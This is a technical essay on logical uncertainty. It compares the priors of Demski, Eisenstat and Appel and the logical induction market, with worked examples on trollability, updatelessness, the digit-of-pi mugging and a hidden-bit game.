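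The workshop's most promising repair was to condition instead on the claim that a statement drawn at random, *with short ones favoured*, is true with probability 90%. The prior's language cannot express the rule for favouring short statements, so the participants would have had to add new symbols for it, and they did not finish the proposal.

### Misleading an agent with true theorems

An agent could give up certainty about theorems, fix a computable prior, and change its probabilities only by conditioning on proofs as they come in. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that someone who announces only true theorems, but chooses which ones, can push such an agent's belief in an unsettled sentence up or down as far as they like.

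Suppose the agent has these probabilities for sentences A and B:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A false | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A has probability 0.5. The troll now proves "A implies B". This removes the case in which A is true and B false and leaves the other three, so the probability of A falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. In terms of odds, the general rule is

new odds of A = P(A and B) / P(not A) = old odds of A × P(B | A)

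The troll can therefore at least halve the odds of A by finding a provable sentence "A implies B" for which the agent's probability of B given A is at most 1/2. The easiest choice for B is a theorem, because anything implies a theorem.

Such a B always exists, because the theorems and the refutable sentences are recursively inseparable. Suppose that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given A. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given A. An algorithm could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing P(φ | A) and comparing it with 1/2, which is impossible. So at least one theorem has a probability of 1/2 or less given A. The troll can find one by listing theorems and using a copy of the agent's prior to compute the probability of each given A.

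To raise belief in A, the troll likewise looks for a theorem B that the agent doubts given "not A" and announces "not A implies B". The agent's new distribution after each announcement is still computable, so the argument applies again. If A starts at even odds, ten announcements against A bring its probability below 0.1%, and twenty in the other direction can then bring it above 99.9%.

The proof shows that if the prior is propositionally consistent and never gives a theorem probability 0, some sentences stay open to manipulation forever. If every sentence eventually reached probability 0 or 1, one could sort theorems from refutable sentences by waiting, since no theorem would reach 0 and no refutable sentence would reach 1. The agent's belief in these open sentences may never converge. It can also be badly wrong about a sentence that someone later proves or refutes.

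The post compares this to the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reasonably reduce someone's trust in the axiom. The troll's announcements are less informative, because B is a theorem and follows from "not A" just as well. The agent goes wrong because it hears only that B follows from A. If the troll also announced "not A implies B", only the two cases in the table above with B true would remain, and the probability of A would return to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

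A commenter on the post suggested that if the theorem prover always followed "A implies B" with "not A implies B", the probability of A would fluctuate only within a certain range. But this remedy puts a condition on the prover instead of improving the prior. The post describes dependence on the order of proofs as a bad sign, since earlier results on logical uncertainty needed few assumptions about the prover. The main concern in the post is that an agent could mislead itself, even without a troll, through the order in which it looks for proofs.

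Conditioning on "it is provable that A implies B" instead of on the implication itself doesn't help either. Demski had proposed such updates in earlier work, for an agent that accepts that whatever is provable is true. The troll can now lower the probability that A is irrefutable. If A is refutable, then A provably implies anything, so the announcement removes none of the cases in which A is refutable. By the same sorting argument, the troll can choose B so that the announcement removes at least half of the weight on the cases in which A is irrefutable. The agent believes that refutable sentences are false, so A can't be more probable than the claim that A is irrefutable, and its probability falls as well. The troll's method works only if the agent gives some probability to A being refutable, or to A being provable when the troll wants to raise A's probability. According to the post, updating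 directly on theorems is therefore slightly worse.

The post also reports an objection that the agent goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. If someone hands you only red balls from a pit, what you should conclude depends on how they pick them. Eisenstat later avoided the theorem's conclusion with a prior that also models the order of proofs.

### Demski's prior and the four requirements

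Demski published the prior about four years before Benson-Tilsen posed the problem, so we have to infer from its definition how well it meets the four requirements.

This prior is not updateless in any form that an agent can compute. The exact prior never changes, and an agent with an oracle that started from the axioms of arithmetic would know the digit from the beginning, refuse to pay Omega and agree with its earlier self. Without the oracle, the agent has to search for contradictions, and its estimate for the digit drifts from 0.5 towards 0. It could stop the drift by capping t, but then its prior would be computable, and a troll can manipulate any computable prior that is propositionally consistent and gives no theorem probability 0.

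The agent uses the same search for contradictions to learn what its policies lead to. Until it finds the proof connecting "my policy is to pay" with "Omega's program pays out", it draws the two sentences almost independently, much as the coin-flip prior does. More searching will reveal the connection, but it may also reveal the digit, and the procedure gives the agent no way to search for only the connection. Someone could add the important connections as axioms at the start, but they would have to know in advance which ones the agent will need.

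The prior does better at letting an agent learn from computations. Every consistent sentence has some chance of being the first one drawn, so the agent can condition on any result that doesn't contradict what it already holds. The amount it learns is less satisfactory, given how the prior treats the 90% claim and general statements.

The exact prior is thin rather than small, because one short definition describes the agent's beliefs at every later time and an analyst could reason from that definition. If the agent fixes t, it has something closer to Christiano's small prior, although an analyst would still know the rule that produced it.

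## Eisenstat's prior, which also models the order of proofs

An agent that expects a troll to announce mostly theorems that count against A has no reason to lose confidence in A when the troll does so. When Demski proved the trollability theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he had not yet found a good way to model such expectations. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on logical uncertainty, then found a prior and an update rule that no choice of theorems can troll, in the sense used in the trollability theorem. Demski published the result in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

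### Sentences as announcements

The construction is Demski's procedure from 2012 with a weaker test for contradictions. Every sentence S has a positive weight μ(S), and the weights add up to 1. The procedure draws sentences at random according to these weights and keeps each one that is propositionally consistent with those already kept.

Eisenstat read the resulting sequence as the order in which "nature", meaning whatever supplies the agent with proofs, announces truths. The agent now assigns probabilities to whole sequences of announcements. When it sees a proof of S at step n, it conditions on "the nth announcement was S" rather than on S alone, and so rules out every sequence with something else in that place.

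Each draw depends on the earlier ones only through the consistency test, so the updated probability of a sentence is its chance of appearing in a fresh run that starts with the announced sentences already kept. Two agents who have heard the same theorems in different orders therefore have the same beliefs.

### A case with five sentences

Suppose there are only five sentences, each with weight 0.2: A, "not A", B, "not B" and "A implies B". The chance that B ends up in the sequence depends on which of them comes first:

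| First announcement | Chance that B is in the sequence |
|---|---|
| A | 2/3 |
| not A | 1/2 |
| B | 1 |
| not B | 0 |
| A implies B | 5/8 |

If A comes first, the next new sentence is equally likely to be B, "not B" or "A implies B". Two of these three lead to B, because A and "A implies B" together rule out "not B". If "A implies B" comes first, the next new sentence is equally likely to be A, "not A", B or "not B". B's chance is 1 after A, 1/2 after "not A", 1 after B and 0 after "not B", so its overall chance is (1 + 1/2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

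Before any announcement, B's probability is the average of the five rows, about 0.558. If nature's first announcement is "A implies B", the agent uses the last row and gives B probability 0.625.

Conditioning on "A implies B" gives a different answer. The implication is false only when A is true and B is false. This happens in a third of the runs that begin with A and a third of those that begin with "not B", so its probability is (1/3 + 1/3) / 5, or about 0.133, which leaves a probability of about 0.867 that the implication is true. The implication holds in every run that contains B, so the probability of B given the implication is 0.558 / 0.867, or about 0.644.

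The two results differ because plain conditioning also keeps runs in which the implication is true but something else came first, such as those that begin with B. B is true in 65% of these other runs and 62.5% of the runs that begin with the implication, so plain conditioning gives the weighted average, 64.4%.

The example also violates Benson-Tilsen's ratio condition, which requires adding a result to the agent's dictionary to have the same effect as conditioning on its truth. The beliefs that Eisenstat's prior gives about which sentences are true therefore form a map from dictionaries to distributions, the more general of Benson-Tilsen's two forms. They come from a single fixed distribution only if that distribution also covers the order of announcements.

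### How far a troll can move a belief

Eisenstat's prior is computable and propositionally consistent, and it gives no theorem probability 0, so it meets the conditions of the trollability theorem. The protection against trolls therefore comes from how the agent updates, and a troll could still manipulate an agent that used this prior but conditioned only on the truth of each theorem.

Suppose the announcements so far have settled neither A nor "not A" by propositional logic, and let Z be the total weight of the sentences still consistent with them. The next draw is A with probability μ(A) / Z. Since Z is at most 1, this is at least μ(A). By the same reasoning, "not A" has a probability of at least μ(not A). Hence

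μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not A)

In the five-sentence case, A's probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8 until the announcements settle whether A is true, because Eisenstat's update starts a fresh run with each announcement and A may always be the next sentence drawn. With plain conditioning, a troll can keep removing cases in which A is true until almost none are left.

The bounds are weak for most sentences, because the weights have to add up to 1. In the mugging with a digit of pi, paying is the better policy as long as the probability that the digit is 1 stays above about 0.0099. At most 101 sentences can have a weight that large, so for any other sentence the bounds allow a troll to push an agent's updated belief across that threshold.

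For instance, let A be the claim that the digit is 1, and let A and "not A" each have a weight of one millionth. Take six unrelated theorems that nobody has announced, each as heavy as its own negation and thousands of times heavier than A. The troll announces that A implies each of them. A fresh run will almost always settle all six before it draws A or "not A". All six come out true with probability 1/64, in which case A has an even chance. If any comes out false, A is ruled out. A's probability therefore falls from about 1/2 to 1/128, or 0.8%. Announcing the six theorems brings it back to about 1/2.

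### Computing the prior and reaching a limit

Demski's original procedure needs an oracle, but Eisenstat's needs only truth tables, which list every combination of true and false for the parts of a compound sentence and can always be completed. To compute the probability of a particular opening sequence, the agent must also know Z at each step. It can approximate Z by listing sentences and adding up the weights of the consistent ones until the total weight of the unlisted sentences is too small to matter.

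The agent also knows in advance how far it has to follow the draws. As long as A is open, each draw settles it with a probability of at least μ(A) + μ(not A). The chance that A is still open after n draws is therefore at most

(1 − μ(A) − μ(not A))^n

In the five-sentence case, this bound is 0.6^10, or 0.6%, after ten draws, so the agent can stop there and know that its estimate is off by at most 0.6%. The calculation is finite, but impractically long for most sentences. If A and "not A" each have a weight of one millionth, it takes about 2.3 million draws to bring the bound down to 1%, and each additional independent part doubles the size of a truth table.

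If Nature announces only theorems, it never announces some sentences, such as the one expressing the consistency of Peano arithmetic. An agent with Eisenstat's prior still expects an answer to every question, because every sentence has a positive weight. Its beliefs about the unanswered questions converge anyway.

A commenter under Demski's post gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a sentence ψ has weight 0.001, and let S be a finite set of sentences, including ψ, large enough that the sentences outside it have a total weight of 0.00001. While ψ is undecided, a run is 100 times as likely to draw ψ as to draw any sentence from outside S. So in at least 99% of runs, sentences in S settle ψ before any sentence outside S is drawn.

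Within the set, all that matters is which combinations of true and false are still possible. Twenty sentences have about a million combinations. Announcements can only rule combinations out, so there must be a last time that one does. After that, no announcement can change the probability of ψ by more than about one percentage point. A larger set gives a tighter limit. A troll can therefore cause only finitely many swings of a given size in the probability of any one sentence, whereas an agent that conditions on the bare theorems may waver forever.

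The combinations that survive depend only on which sentences nature eventually announces, so the order of the announcements does not affect the limit. If nature eventually announces every theorem of Peano arithmetic, each theorem reaches probability 1, and the limit is a fully coherent distribution over the ways of completing the theory. This holds even though the procedure tests only for propositional consistency.

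### Patterns that nobody has announced

Demski returned to the prior in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), where he calls it "dumb". An agent that uses it assumes that if some law makes everything fit a pattern, the agent will eventually observe that law directly, and it does not look for hidden rules behind the announcements.

Suppose each sentence has the same weight as its negation, and nature has announced that 900 of the first 1,000 statements in a series are true and the other 100 are false. The agent still gives the next statement a probability of 1/2, unless an announced sentence connects it with the earlier ones.

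General statements fare little better. Let U be "every number has property F". A truth table treats U as one unit, so a million announced instances have no effect on U's probability. Nature could also announce "U implies F(n)" for each n. Any exception would then rule out U, so the million instances support U by removing a million possible exceptions. But a run is still as likely to draw "not U" as U, and the probability of U does not rise much above 1/2.

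If U is much heavier than the next instance, most runs settle U first. The next instance is then certain if U comes out true and has probability 1/2 if U comes out false, so its overall probability is 3/4. A billion further instances would barely change this probability.

An agent with Eisenstat's prior also has a fixed model of the announcer, so it never learns which strategy the announcer is using. Even after a thousand theorems that all count against A, it treats the next announcement as a fresh draw using the original weights.

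Demski asks whether a prior could learn deeper rules and remain untrollable. His 2020 post argues for a negative answer to a nearby question. It describes a listener who hears a series of claims from a speaker, and it sets four conditions:

- The listener gives some weight to every way of listing sentences that a program could carry out.
- The listener believes the speaker to be honest, so that P(X | the speaker claims X) = 1.
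- The probabilities of a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- The listener's beliefs are computable.

According to the post, no listener can meet all four. One of the listener's hypotheses must be that the speaker is slowly working through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Suppose this hypothesis starts with weight 0.001 and is true. Programs that predict something else drop out as soon as they are wrong, and the total weight of those that agree so far but will diverge later shrinks towards zero. Once that total is below 0.001, the listener is more than 50% sure that the speaker will eventually claim every theorem. Because it trusts the speaker, it must give every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. An algorithm could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by looking up the listener's beliefs, but no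 algorithm can separate them.

Demski presents this as a proof sketch and labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)". He concedes that it does not deal with trolling directly. In the comments, he agrees that it would be better framed as a negative result about whether one can modify Eisenstat's prior to learn more. The argument does not apply to Eisenstat's prior itself because that prior includes no hypothesis about a speaker who works through the theorems.

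One commenter blames the honesty condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. In the commenter's version, the agent trusts only what the speaker says in the next 1,000 steps, and it learns this through partial hypotheses that don't try to predict everything. Demski replies that such an agent could not conceive of a perfectly honest speaker. He finds this unsatisfying, though he grants that one can't always get every property one wants.

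Success at learning general statements also has a drawback. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Will Sawin and Demski proved a limit on computable distributions that become certain of the true statements of the form "every number has property F", where a program can check F for each number. Under some plausible further conditions, these distributions come to disbelieve true statements of the more complex form "for every number there is another that stands in relation R to it".

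### Appel's random constraints

Alex Appel tried to make Eisenstat's prior learn rules in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018). He based his attempt on the variant of Demski's prior that draws programs which print lists of sentences. Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague developed this variant, according to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. The variant gives positive probability to some infinite lists, so an agent that has checked many sentences on such a list becomes more confident of the rest.

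Appel argues that one can't combine this with Eisenstat's guarantee about computing time. A program that prints a list may print a given sentence φ at any later time or never, so waiting can't settle what the program implies about φ. He proposes instead to draw programs that read a string of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit that depends on the string's length. Each program acts as a constraint. One constraint is propositional consistency. Another rejects any string that contains both "program t prints φ" and "not φ", which amounts to trusting t. Eisenstat's prior is the special case with propositional consistency as the only constraint.

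The procedure keeps a string of sentences and a pool of programs, both empty at first. Each round has the following steps:

1. Draw a program at random. Add it to the pool if it accepts every earlier stage of the string in time, and otherwise discard it for good.
2. Draw a sentence φ, where φ and "not φ" are equally likely.
3. Test every program in the pool on the string extended by φ and on the string extended by "not φ". Discard those that run out of time or reject both.
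4. Some of the remaining programs accept only φ and others accept only "not φ". Add one of the two sentences at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs on each side, and discard the programs on the losing side.

If the programs that accept only φ have a total weight of 0.03 and those that accept only "not φ" have a total weight of 0.01, the procedure adds φ with probability 0.75. Appel chose weighted odds because a fair coin would get half of the disputed cases wrong forever. If the agent updates on true theorems, a true constraint keeps its weight. Programs that disagree with it drop out when they are wrong, so the total weight of those that can still disagree shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the agent therefore trusts the true constraints for longer and longer stretches of future sentences.

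Appel gives the algorithm in full, but his post has only informal arguments and no complete proof. His most important claims, which he puts under the heading "Handwaving", are that an agent can approximate the probabilities in a time known beforehand, that it can condition on sentences and on constraints, and that it will learn every true constraint that a program can check within the time limit. He also expected that the prior would not need full propositional consistency for its beliefs to become coherent in the limit. He thought a simpler constraint would be enough, one that rejects any string containing "if a and b and c, then not φ" together with a, b, c and φ.

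That last expectation ran into trouble, as Appel reported in an update to the post. Take a string with these four sentences:

- a implies "not φ"
- a
- b implies φ
- b

The simpler constraint accepts the string, because neither φ nor "not φ" is in it yet. It will reject φ as the next sentence because of the first two lines, and "not φ" because of the last two. The procedure then throws out the constraint for forbidding both a sentence and its negation. A truth table would have prevented this by rejecting b, since the first three sentences already imply that b is false.

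If the procedure runs long enough, it is nearly certain to end up in such a corner. An agent that uses it would become almost sure that a rule that has held in every case so far will eventually fail. Appel wanted the agent to be able to believe that such rules hold forever.

He proposed letting the procedure stop when it gets stuck, and then rescaling the probabilities. If φ comes up first in 30% of runs, "not φ" comes up first in 20%, and the rest stop before reaching either, φ would get 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. In a final edit, he says that approximation in a known time is still possible with very loose bounds, and promises to write up the proof.

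Two oddities remain. The pool keeps growing, so the agent expects the future to be more orderly than the past. The procedure also has to reach φ or "not φ" by a known time, so the agent has difficulty believing that neither will appear among the theorems for an astronomically long time.

### Both priors and the four requirements

Eisenstat and Appel offer theories of logical uncertainty, and neither presents his prior as thin. But their definitions are enough to work out much of how the priors compare with Benson-Tilsen's requirements.

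Eisenstat's prior comes close to being updateless. An agent computes it more precisely by listing more sentences and filling in more truth tables, without running the program that calculates the digit of pi or searching for proofs in arithmetic. The estimates approach a number that doesn't depend on the digit's actual value, and is 1/2 if the weights are symmetric between the two values. An agent that scores its policies by this prior will pay Omega however long it deliberates, which is not true of an agent that approximates Demski's prior.

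The exception is propositional logic. Suppose Omega bets on whether some assignment of true and false to 1,000 variables satisfies a complicated formula. The exact prior already contains the answer, but finding it may take a truth table with 2^1000 rows. An agent that uses a quicker approximation may discover the answer while refining its prior, and then its earlier and later selves disagree about the bet. Appel's version is more flexible because it can leave such formulas uncertain.

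Eisenstat's prior makes it harder for an agent to know the consequences of its policies, although a designer can supply particular links. If the first announcement is "f prints 1 if and only if the digit is 1", the agent knows that running f will win the straight bet, yet the probability that the digit is 1 stays at 1/2. A general rule about programs is less useful because the truth-table test does not derive any instance from it, so the designer would have to announce each instance separately.

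Eisenstat's model of the announcer also leaves out the agent's own choices. An agent that runs f learns its output next, but the model draws the next announcement at random whatever the agent decides to run. To compare plans for using its computing time, the agent would have to add a model of how its choices affect the announcements.

The prior technically meets the requirement about learning, since an agent can condition on any result that propositional logic has not already ruled out. But the agent learns little beyond what the results imply by truth table, as the series of 1,000 statements illustrates. Like Demski's exact prior, this prior is thin rather than small.

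Appel's prior would learn better if his conjectures hold, and it might pick up the link between policies and Omega's payments from examples. This learning would make it less updateless. Suppose the agent has conditioned on many theorems, and the surviving programs include one that calculates digits of pi and rejects false claims about them. To estimate the probability of a claim about a new digit, the agent has to run that program, which calculates the digit. The probability then moves towards 0 or 1, even though nobody has told the agent the digit.

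Before any theorems come in, programs that favour true claims have no such advantage, and the digit's probability may stay near 1/2. But at that stage the agent also has not learned what its policies lead to. A designer could shorten the time limit until no program in the pool can calculate the digit, but the agent would also miss every rule that takes longer than the new limit to check.

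## Logical induction: what traders learn and why the market cannot be asked about it

Appel could only conjecture that his prior would learn rules from examples. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen use a single condition on bets to prove that logical inductors do learn this way, and to prove much else about them.

### Sentences as shares

In a logical inductor, every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market sets new prices for the shares each day, and an agent reads a price of 75 cents as a probability of 75%. The algorithm writes down finitely many prices a day, and every sentence it has not reached yet has price 0.

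A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of proved sentences, each containing the one before. In the standard example, the set for day n holds all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it is consistent with that day's set under propositional logic.

A trader is a program that issues orders each day, and its orders may depend on all prices up to and including today's. Suppose it buys three shares of A at 40 cents and sells two shares of B at 30 cents, for a net cost of 60 cents. It gains $2.40 if A is true and B is false, and loses $2.60 if A is false and B is true. Once the deductive process outputs "B implies A", a world where A is false and B is true is no longer plausible, so the worst remaining outcome is a loss of 60 cents, when both are false.

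A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible at the time, is bounded below but not above. For example, if a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. If the sentence is announced as proved on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10, and it gains 50 cents a day forever after that.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. If the deductive process outputs "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if the axioms settle neither sentence.

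A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion is a weaker version of the traditional rule against accepting bets that are certain to lose, because it allows any trader a finite profit.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

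Traders' orders depend on today's prices, and today's prices must take those orders into account. This circularity causes a problem for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, because a trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit whatever the price was. The definition therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. On an infinite sequence of such self-referring sentences, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents.

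On day n, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Take the first n programs from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. A program that exceeds its time limit or prints an invalid order makes no trade.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with budget b scales its orders down so that its total loss cannot exceed b dollars in any plausible world.
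3. Add up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b).
4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world.

The list of budgets is infinite, but budgets above a certain size don't restrict a trader's orders, so the algorithm can still calculate the sum.

Step 4 always succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here the points are lists of prices, and the map adds to each price the number of shares that the combined order would buy (a negative number if it sells), cutting off the result at 0 and 1. If the combined order for A is 3 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, the map leaves p = 0.6 unchanged, because the order there is zero. If the combined order is 2 − p shares, it is positive at every price, and the fixed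 point is p = 1. A share bought for $1 can't make a profit, so at such a fixed point the combined order gains nothing in any world. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

The weights then protect the market against every trader at once. The combined order gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1 over all time. The copies together can lose at most $2, since the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b is 2. If a single copy's profit is G, its weighted share of that profit can therefore be no more than $3:

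2^−(k+b) × G ≤ 3, so G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b)

The first trader on the list, with a budget of $1, can never make more than $12. For the twentieth, this argument gives a limit of about $6.3 million. Every trader's gains have some limit, which is all the criterion requires.

The designer can list the traders in any order, and the choice gives the market an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to pick up some patterns before others. Traders near the top have a large influence on early prices, but any order that includes every trader still yields a logical inductor. Two agents with the same axioms and the same theorems can disagree for a very long time because they list their traders differently. A designer can't save time by dropping the late traders, since an omitted trader might exploit the market. One suggestion for a criterion that takes less computation is to guard only against traders with short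 programs and to list those in order of complexity.

### What the criterion guarantees

To prove each of the main theorems, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen suppose that the market lacks some good property and describe a trader that would exploit the fault. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top forever. No trader can do this, so every price converges. The limiting prices are coherent and give every theorem probability 1.

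Demski's 2012 approximations also become coherent in the limit. Logical inductors improve on them by learning patterns before the proofs are found. If an algorithm can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... whose proofs take 1, 10, 100, ... days to find, then by the provability induction theorem, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

To see why, suppose the price of φₙ on day n falls below 90 cents again and again. A trader can buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, and then repeat the trade. It makes at least 10 cents each time and never has more than 90 cents at stake. Because there is no interest and no closing date, the trader loses nothing by waiting even a million years for a proof, and its profits grow without limit.

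Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input. For large enough n, the market prices the claim for input n near $1 by day n, however long the program takes to run. Prices also reflect relations between sentences that are still uncertain individually. The prices of "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" come to add up to about $1 well before the output is known.

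When no efficient strategy can tell which statements in a sequence are true, the market's prices approach the frequency of true ones. An example is the decimal digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of powers of fixed height. If these digits are as hard to predict as they appear, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays near there until someone can work out the digit.

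Another group of theorems concerns the market's own later prices. Write Pₙ for the prices on day n, Eₙ for an expected value calculated from them, and f(n) for a later day. Then, for a series of sentences that an algorithm can list efficiently,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

so today's price is close to the average of the prices expected on the later day. Roughly speaking, if the market is told that its later price for φₙ will be above 95 cents, its price today under that condition is at least about 95 cents.

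This trust in later beliefs does not remove the conflict in the mugging. Today's price of 50 cents for the far digit is the average of a later price near $0 and a later price near $1, as the theorem requires. An agent with these prices should let its later self choose a side in a straight bet on the digit. But it should still bind that later self to pay Omega, because at today's prices the commitment is worth $4,950 and leaving the choice open is worth nothing.

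All the guarantees concern what happens eventually, with no deadline. The criterion ignores any finite number of days, so a logical inductor would remain one even if its prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen acknowledge that the algorithm's running time is abysmal and that there is no computable bound on how soon its prices become good. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal that statisticians found useful as a model.

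### A calculation that nobody announced

A simplified market with two kinds of trader shows how prices can come to reflect a result without an announcement. Each day the market prices one claim of the form "this binary digit of pi is 1", and the deductive process announces the answer the next day. One trader, the calculator, starts with $1 and works out each digit on the day the market prices it. The other traders start with $99 between them and give every digit an even chance of being 1.

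Each trader divides its money between the claim and its negation in proportion to its own probabilities. The price of the claim is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. On the first day the digit is a 1, so the price is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

The calculator spends its dollar on 1.98 shares, which are worth $1.98 after the announcement. The others are left with $98.02. The ratio of the calculator's wealth to theirs has gone from 1:99 to 2:99, and it doubles with every further digit.

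| Digits announced so far | Calculator's wealth | Price of the next claim if it is true | Price of the next claim if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 5 | $24.43 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 10 | $91.18 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| 13 | $98.81 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

Suppose Omega's offer concerns the fourteenth digit, which is 0. On the first day, before the calculator has worked on it, the claim that it is 1 has a price of 0.5, and the policy of paying is worth $4,950. On the fourteenth day the price is 0.006, so paying is worth 10,000 × 0.006 − 100 × 0.994, or about −$40, and the agent refuses. The deductive process has not announced this digit, and the agent has neither calculated it nor conditioned on it. The price fell because the calculator had grown rich from the 13 earlier announcements.

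The full algorithm has no such simple rule for prices, but wealth plays the same role. Each day, a budgeted copy of a trader can spend its original budget plus whatever it has won, so successful traders can place larger orders.

Hidden learning also occurs outside this example, in any market that meets the criterion, whatever algorithm produces its prices. An efficient algorithm can compute the nth binary digit of pi in time for day n, so it can also write down a series of true sentences such as "digit 1 is 0", "digit 2 is 0" and "digit 3 is 1". Each sentence is a theorem, so provability induction applies, and the day-n price of the correct statement about digit n approaches $1 as n grows. This holds even if the deductive process does not output the digit until day 2^n.

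Other traders can also use a result without repeating the calculation, because their orders can depend on past prices. One trader may buy "program g prints 1" whenever the price of "program f prints 1" goes up, because that trade has made money before. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen point out that a trader doesn't even need information about what a sentence means. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the other. The market's knowledge consists of many such partial strategies and the wealth each has accumulated, so there is no separate entry for the fourteenth digit that someone could delete.

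### Asking the market what would have happened

To choose a policy in the mugging, the agent wants to know what follows if the digit is 1, even after the calculator has found a 0. The natural approach is to use a conditional price, defined as

P(X | C) = P(X and C) / P(C)

with the value set to 1 whenever the division would give 1 or more, or would divide by 0. The cap is necessary because a young market may not yet have connected the price of "X and C" with the price of C. In Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen's example, "X and C" costs 12 cents on day 17 and C costs 1 cent, which without the cap would give a probability of 1,200%.

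In the simplified market, let C be the claim that the fourteenth digit is 1, and X the claim that Omega's program pays out to an agent with the paying policy. Suppose the calculator has also studied Omega's program and is sure that C implies X, while the other traders give X an even chance. Just before the calculator works out the digit, it gives C probability 1/2. The conditional price of X given C is then 0.994, because the calculator owns nearly all the money.

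After the calculation, the trader that understood Omega's program stops putting money on C, so it no longer influences the answer. The other traders alone set the price of C at 0.006 and the price of "X and C" at 0.003, and the conditional price of X given C drops to 0.5. An error of a tenth of a cent in the price of "X and C" would shift that conditional price by 17 percentage points.

Once the deductive process proves that the digit is 0 and the price of C reaches exactly 0, the cap sets every probability conditional on C to 1, including those of both "Omega pays out" and "Omega does not pay out".

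Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence C produces a logical inductor for the axioms together with C, but this theorem does not help when the axioms refute C. The enlarged set of axioms is then contradictory, so from some day on no world is plausible, and no trader's plausible net worth can grow without limit. Every list of prices therefore meets the criterion, including absurd ones. The theorem is informative only for conditions that the axioms leave open, which explains the later interest in markets that are shown no theorems.

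One could instead rerun the market from the beginning with a false announcement in place of the true one. In the example, the announcement on the day after the fourteenth would be "the digit is 1". The calculator would still compute a 0, bet all its money on it, and lose everything. Traders that can't calculate digits would then control the market. The rerun shows what the prices would have been if the announcements had become unreliable, but the agent wanted to know about a digit with a different value. The two inductors in *Doubts about Updatelessness* faced a similar problem, since Omega's surgery worked on one and missed the relevant traders in the other.

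### The hidden-bit game

An agent using a logical inductor can fail even in a game with a random bit, where both values are possible, so the trouble does not come only from asking about impossible digits.

In each round, someone tosses a fair coin to fix a bit b that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The agent sees b and takes either $5 or $10; call its choice A. A predictor with much more computing power uses a logical inductor of its own, with prices Q, but it learns the bit only long afterwards. By stipulation, it can also work out correctly what the agent would do if it were shown either value. The agent's utility for the round is

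A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 given b = 0)^1000

so when the bit is 1, it receives a bonus of up to $100 for being the sort of agent that takes the $5 when the bit is 0. The exponent makes the bonus very sensitive to doubt. If the predictor is 99% sure, the bonus is less than half a cent. Taking the $5 on a 0 costs $5 in half the rounds and brings the bonus in the other half, so it is worthwhile only if the predictor is at least 99.7% sure.

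With a predictor that is always right, the four possible policies do as follows:

| Policy | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 on a 0 and 10 on a 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 10 on a 0 and 5 on a 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

Suppose that in each round the agent takes whichever sum looks better at its latest prices, except in a small share of rounds, when it chooses at random to gather evidence about both choices. When b is 0, the bonus is multiplied by zero, so taking $10 is better by $5. When b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0. Its actual choice doesn't affect that, so taking $10 is again better by $5. The agent therefore learns to take $10 almost always, and it averages about $10 a round when it could have averaged $57.50.

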